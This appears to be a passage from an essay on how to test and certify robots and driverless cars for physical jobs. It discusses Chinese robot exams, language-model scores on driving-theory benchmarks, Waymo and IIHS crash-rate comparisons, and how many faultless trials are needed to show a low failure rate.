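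Other Chinese tests check whether a robot's body functions reliably. Xinhua's *Inside a humanoid robot's final exam* (2026) shows humanoids in Tianjin going through boxing, balance checks and repeated walking before they go to work. 京报网's *机器人也要上学备考，央视揭秘机器人专属高考* (2026) reports over 600 certificates under a national quality scheme for robot products, and a standard for testing embodied AI that took effect in June 2026. A month later, an industry analyst said in 崔's *机器人上岗前也要上学考证* (2026) that the market still had no generally accepted way to grade what robots can do.

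The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026 came closer to a vocational performance test. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes a hotel contest in which robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms and make beds. Judges looked at how much of the work each robot completed, whether it collided with anything and how smoothly it worked. In a restaurant contest, robots lost points if they set a microwave timer more than a minute off or spilled too much of a drink. A remotely controlled robot could earn only half the score of an autonomous one.

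An official involved in the games said that performance there was evidence of commercial viability. The tasks came from real workplaces, so it is some evidence. But Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, warned that models that succeed nearly every time in controlled settings can do much worse when the object or surroundings change. Robot schools try to prepare robots for such changes. Xinhua's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026) describes a national training base where more than 140 robots practise in over 40 settings, including kitchens, farms and a mock mine tunnel. This variety should help, but measuring how much requires testing the robots in an unfamiliar setting.

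### What a practical exam for a machine would have to fix

Suppose an examining board wanted to test whether a robot can drill holes in metal plates as a machinist does. It would first have to decide which equipment the robot may use. A human candidate works at an equipped station, but a robot's makers might want to bring a special clamp or mark the table for its cameras. The board could allow this if customers will have the same equipment. It would also have to state who sets up the machine and whether anyone may help during the test.

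The robot should not see the test plates in advance. The board could vary the hole positions and the metal, and include a plate that is too defective to use. It should also move the cameras and the starting positions of the plates. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot-control models are usually more sensitive to these changes than to different lighting or backgrounds. It also says that benchmarks for these models focus on unfamiliar conditions rather than speed, safety or repeatability, all of which a licensing exam would need to measure.

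The clock should keep running while the model computes, and examiners should watch the whole run and the minutes after it. The model should fail if it reaches towards a spinning drill or leaves the machine running unattended, even if the hole is perfect. Examiners would also have to test abilities they assume human candidates have, such as noticing a loose vice or stopping when someone walks up to the machine.

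One well-drilled plate would be weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If the robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of N successes in a row is pᴺ. To be 95% confident that p is at least 0.95, the board would need 59 attempts without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To be equally confident that p is at least 0.99, it would need 299. The attempts would have to cover the range of plates and conditions the robot will meet at work, because success on 59 identical plates would only show that the robot can drill that plate. At an hour per attempt, the shorter test would take about a week and a half of eight-hour working days.

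Human candidates never face such a test, because their training and work record supply much of the missing evidence. A robot's advantage is that its makers can copy it. If the copies are alike, several could take the exam at once, and one result could cover thousands of machines. The certificate would have to name the exact hardware and software, and an update to the model or a different gripper could require a new test.

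One could object that these tests expect machines to work the way people do. A dishwasher doesn't scrub plates as a person does, and a computer-controlled drilling machine doesn't need a feel for the metal. If a factory can hold every plug in a fixture that guides it into the socket, a robot may not need the skill that GPT-6-Astra lacked in its 11 attempts. On this view, examiners should judge only the finished product, because judging how smoothly a robot moves rewards it for resembling a person.

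A machine should be free to use its own method, as the objection says, but examiners can't always judge the method's effects from the product. A surgical instrument may look clean without being sterile, and a weld may look sound while hiding a crack. Where the product doesn't reveal such faults, the board has to inspect the process or use a test that finds them, whether a person or a machine did the work. The board must also say which workplace the result applies to. A robot that passes with a special fixture has shown that it can do the job in factories that install the fixture, but not that it can wire old houses, where nobody has prepared the sockets.

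## Driving as a case where machines are judged by their record

Driving is a physical job with a written test, a practical test and a large public record of machines doing the work. According to The AA, the UK theory test has 50 multiple-choice questions and 14 video clips in which candidates click when they spot a developing hazard, and candidates must pass both parts. Language models have answered many questions like those in the multiple-choice part. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

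These results come from different machines. The taxis run on purpose-built driving systems with their own sensors, not on chat models that passed a theory test, so their safety record is not evidence of how well a chat model would drive.

### Language models on theory questions

Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built a benchmark called DriveQA from the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. It has about 26,000 text questions and 448,000 questions with pictures, most of them from a driving simulator. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, did best among the models that had no extra training on DriveQA:

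| Questions | GPT-4o, right answers |
|---|---|
| All text questions | 92% |
| Text: right of way and choice of lane | 97% |
| Text: speed and distance limits | 77% |
| Pictures: right of way at a junction | 51–60% |
| Pictures: traffic signs in the simulator | 94–95% |
| Pictures: traffic signs in real photographs | 85% |

GPT-4o's overall score of 92% would clear the UK's pass mark of 86%. But GPT-4o was given relevant handbook passages when it answered the text questions, and it had also drafted those questions, which people then checked. Both may have raised its score. It got 79% on a harder set of text questions, and the same on signs when the wrong options came from the same category as the right one.

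The weak result on limits fits a general weakness with exact numbers, but limits also differ between states, so a model can reproduce a real rule from the wrong state. The results on right of way matter more for driving. GPT-4o nearly always identified who should go first when a question described the junction in words, but it was right only a little more than half the time when it had to work out the positions of the cars from a picture. The two sets contain different questions, so the pictures may not explain the entire gap. Still, drivers have to work from what they see, without a written description. After training on DriveQA, Mini-InternVL, a much smaller model, got 74% to 87% of the junction pictures right, so training on such pictures helps a great deal, at least within the same simulator.

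Wei and colleagues also tested whether learning theory improves driving decisions. They trained two small models on DriveQA and asked them to predict a car's path over the next three seconds in recorded traffic. One model's average error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres, while the other's fell only from 2.98 to 2.91. In a separate task, a model chose actions for road scenes and was scored from 0 to 1. Theory training alone lowered its score from 0.55 to 0.41. When the model also trained on the road scenes themselves, adding theory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.73. Theory seems to have helped mainly in combination with practice on the task. The models did not control a car in either experiment, so a bad prediction never put them in a worse position for the next one.

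Later work has moved towards scenes that unfold over time. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 models on over 2,600 scenarios. The best, Qwen-VL-Max, got 57% right, and people got 62.5%. People missed more than a third of the questions, so the test probably captures little of what they rely on in traffic, and the narrow gap doesn't suggest that Qwen-VL-Max drives almost as well as a person. *Vision and Language* (2026) similarly criticizes driving questions in general because they usually test whether a model describes or reasons about a scene correctly, not whether it brakes or yields more safely as a result.

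Theory scores can also underrate people who drive every day. When Direct Line (2025), a British insurer, gave drivers 15 theory questions, 95% scored below the pass mark of 13. Fifteen questions make a rough test, but most of these drivers presumably make their daily trips without crashing.

### Crashes per mile

The American company Waymo publishes both its crashes and its mileage. Its taxis are what engineers call Level 4 vehicles, which can do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares them with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas:

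| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row reflects about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts every crash in these categories, whoever was at fault.

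Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. One of these, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. These include tiny bumps that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

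Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, though only two such crashes occurred. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Disputes over the comparison

The human crash figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Including them is right for a city that wants to know whether replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes. But it sets a lower standard than a driving examiner applies, since the examiner normally sees a sober candidate who is paying attention. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

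Human-driven cars are also older on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that accounted for this difference, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles, and 86% lower than for the newest ones. Bodily injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

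Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco depend heavily on how researchers count crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo uses a figure of 6.71. Unlike Teoh and colleagues, Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Allowing for unreported crashes multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, so most of the difference must come from the choice of streets and other details.

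Both choices are defensible, but a sceptic can compare Waymo's higher count of its own injury crashes with the lower human figures from IIHS. The periods differ, and the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes injuries that people might never report. Even so, Waymo's rate is about 47% lower in San Francisco, and it is also lower in the other three cities that both sources cover. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but changing the human benchmark doesn't remove it.

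The injury figures are also harder to interpret because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all companies with those of human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The figure was 44% for crashes of driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

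The companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to classify, from these reports, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the language model identified it as such in only seven. The company's wording apparently caused the errors, and it could mislead human readers too. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still about 44% below the human rate.

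### How many faultless trials are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a machine can go a long time without one and still be more dangerous than a person. The reasoning that set the number of faultless attempts for the drilling robot also gives a general rule. If p is the chance of failure on each trial, its 95% upper bound after n faultless trials is the value at which such a run has only a 5% chance:

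(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n trials, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American policy institute RAND. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show a rate no worse than that, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

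Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless Waymo miles they studied. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the rate was probably below six per 100 million miles. The human drivers in their comparison were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so Waymo's rate could have been lower than theirs or more than twice as high. Waymo has since driven more than five times as far, but it still doesn't report fatal crashes separately, saying the mileage is too low for a statistically significant result.

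In a trade, 300 jobs without a fault show a failure rate below about 1%. A robot electrician doing one job per working day would need well over a year to complete them. A single fault raises the requirement to about 473 jobs. A 1% failure rate would be good enough for many jobs, but it would be unacceptable if each failure were a fire. Showing that fires happen on fewer than one job in 10,000 would take about 30,000 jobs without one. In every case, someone also has to inspect the work, because a loose connection behind a wall may not cause trouble for years.

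### New cities and new software

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, which is doubtful when a machine moves to a new place. Waymo's published comparison covers streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but it leaves out freeways and includes little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to go driverless in Denver, where winters are snowy, and had begun testing its system in a new car model with a specialist on board.

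The existing record still gives some reason for optimism about new cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is at least 65% below its human benchmark in each of the five cities, all of which were once new to the system. Applying this record to another warm city with similar streets is a modest extrapolation, but applying it to a snowstorm is a much bigger one, because the 271 million miles were driven without snow and provide no direct evidence about driving in it.

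Software updates raise a similar problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. It drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months without a death to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and engineers would be unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long.

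More frequent failures show up much sooner. In four million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes at the benchmark rate Waymo uses, and Waymo's cars would normally have about three. If an update made the cars as bad as average drivers, the company could notice within a week or two. It couldn't rely on mileage to find an error that kills someone once in 50 million miles. Waymo therefore approves each release on the basis of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A good record is evidence that this approval process works, so it supports the safety of the latest release only indirectly.

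The record also reflects the whole service, including the human agents Waymo's cars can contact for information in unusual situations. A company that bought the same software without that support could get different results.

### Other physical work

Even within driving, one company's record can't establish that another company's cars are safe. In the IIHS data, General Motors' Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Waymo had 64. But Cruise did not publish its mileage, so these counts don't show which company's cars crashed more often per mile. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

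No other physical occupation seems to have a comparable public record as of late 2026. Such a record needs a count of failures and a count of the work done, for both machines and people. For driving, the police record people's crashes and government agencies estimate how far they drive. No similar system seems to count how many holes machinists drill or how many patients nurses lift, or how often those tasks go wrong. The inspection robot that went to work in a Tianjin factory could build a record, but reports of its graduation gave no rate of missed faults. For welding, hairdressing and moving patients, there is little autonomous work to count.

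Some trades could build a record quickly. If the manicure device reaches the planned 850 salons and each gives ten manicures a day, it will do 30,000 in less than four days. If none caused a cut, that would show an injury rate below about one in 10,000, provided every salon reported its injuries. The company would still need to find out how often human manicurists cut their customers.
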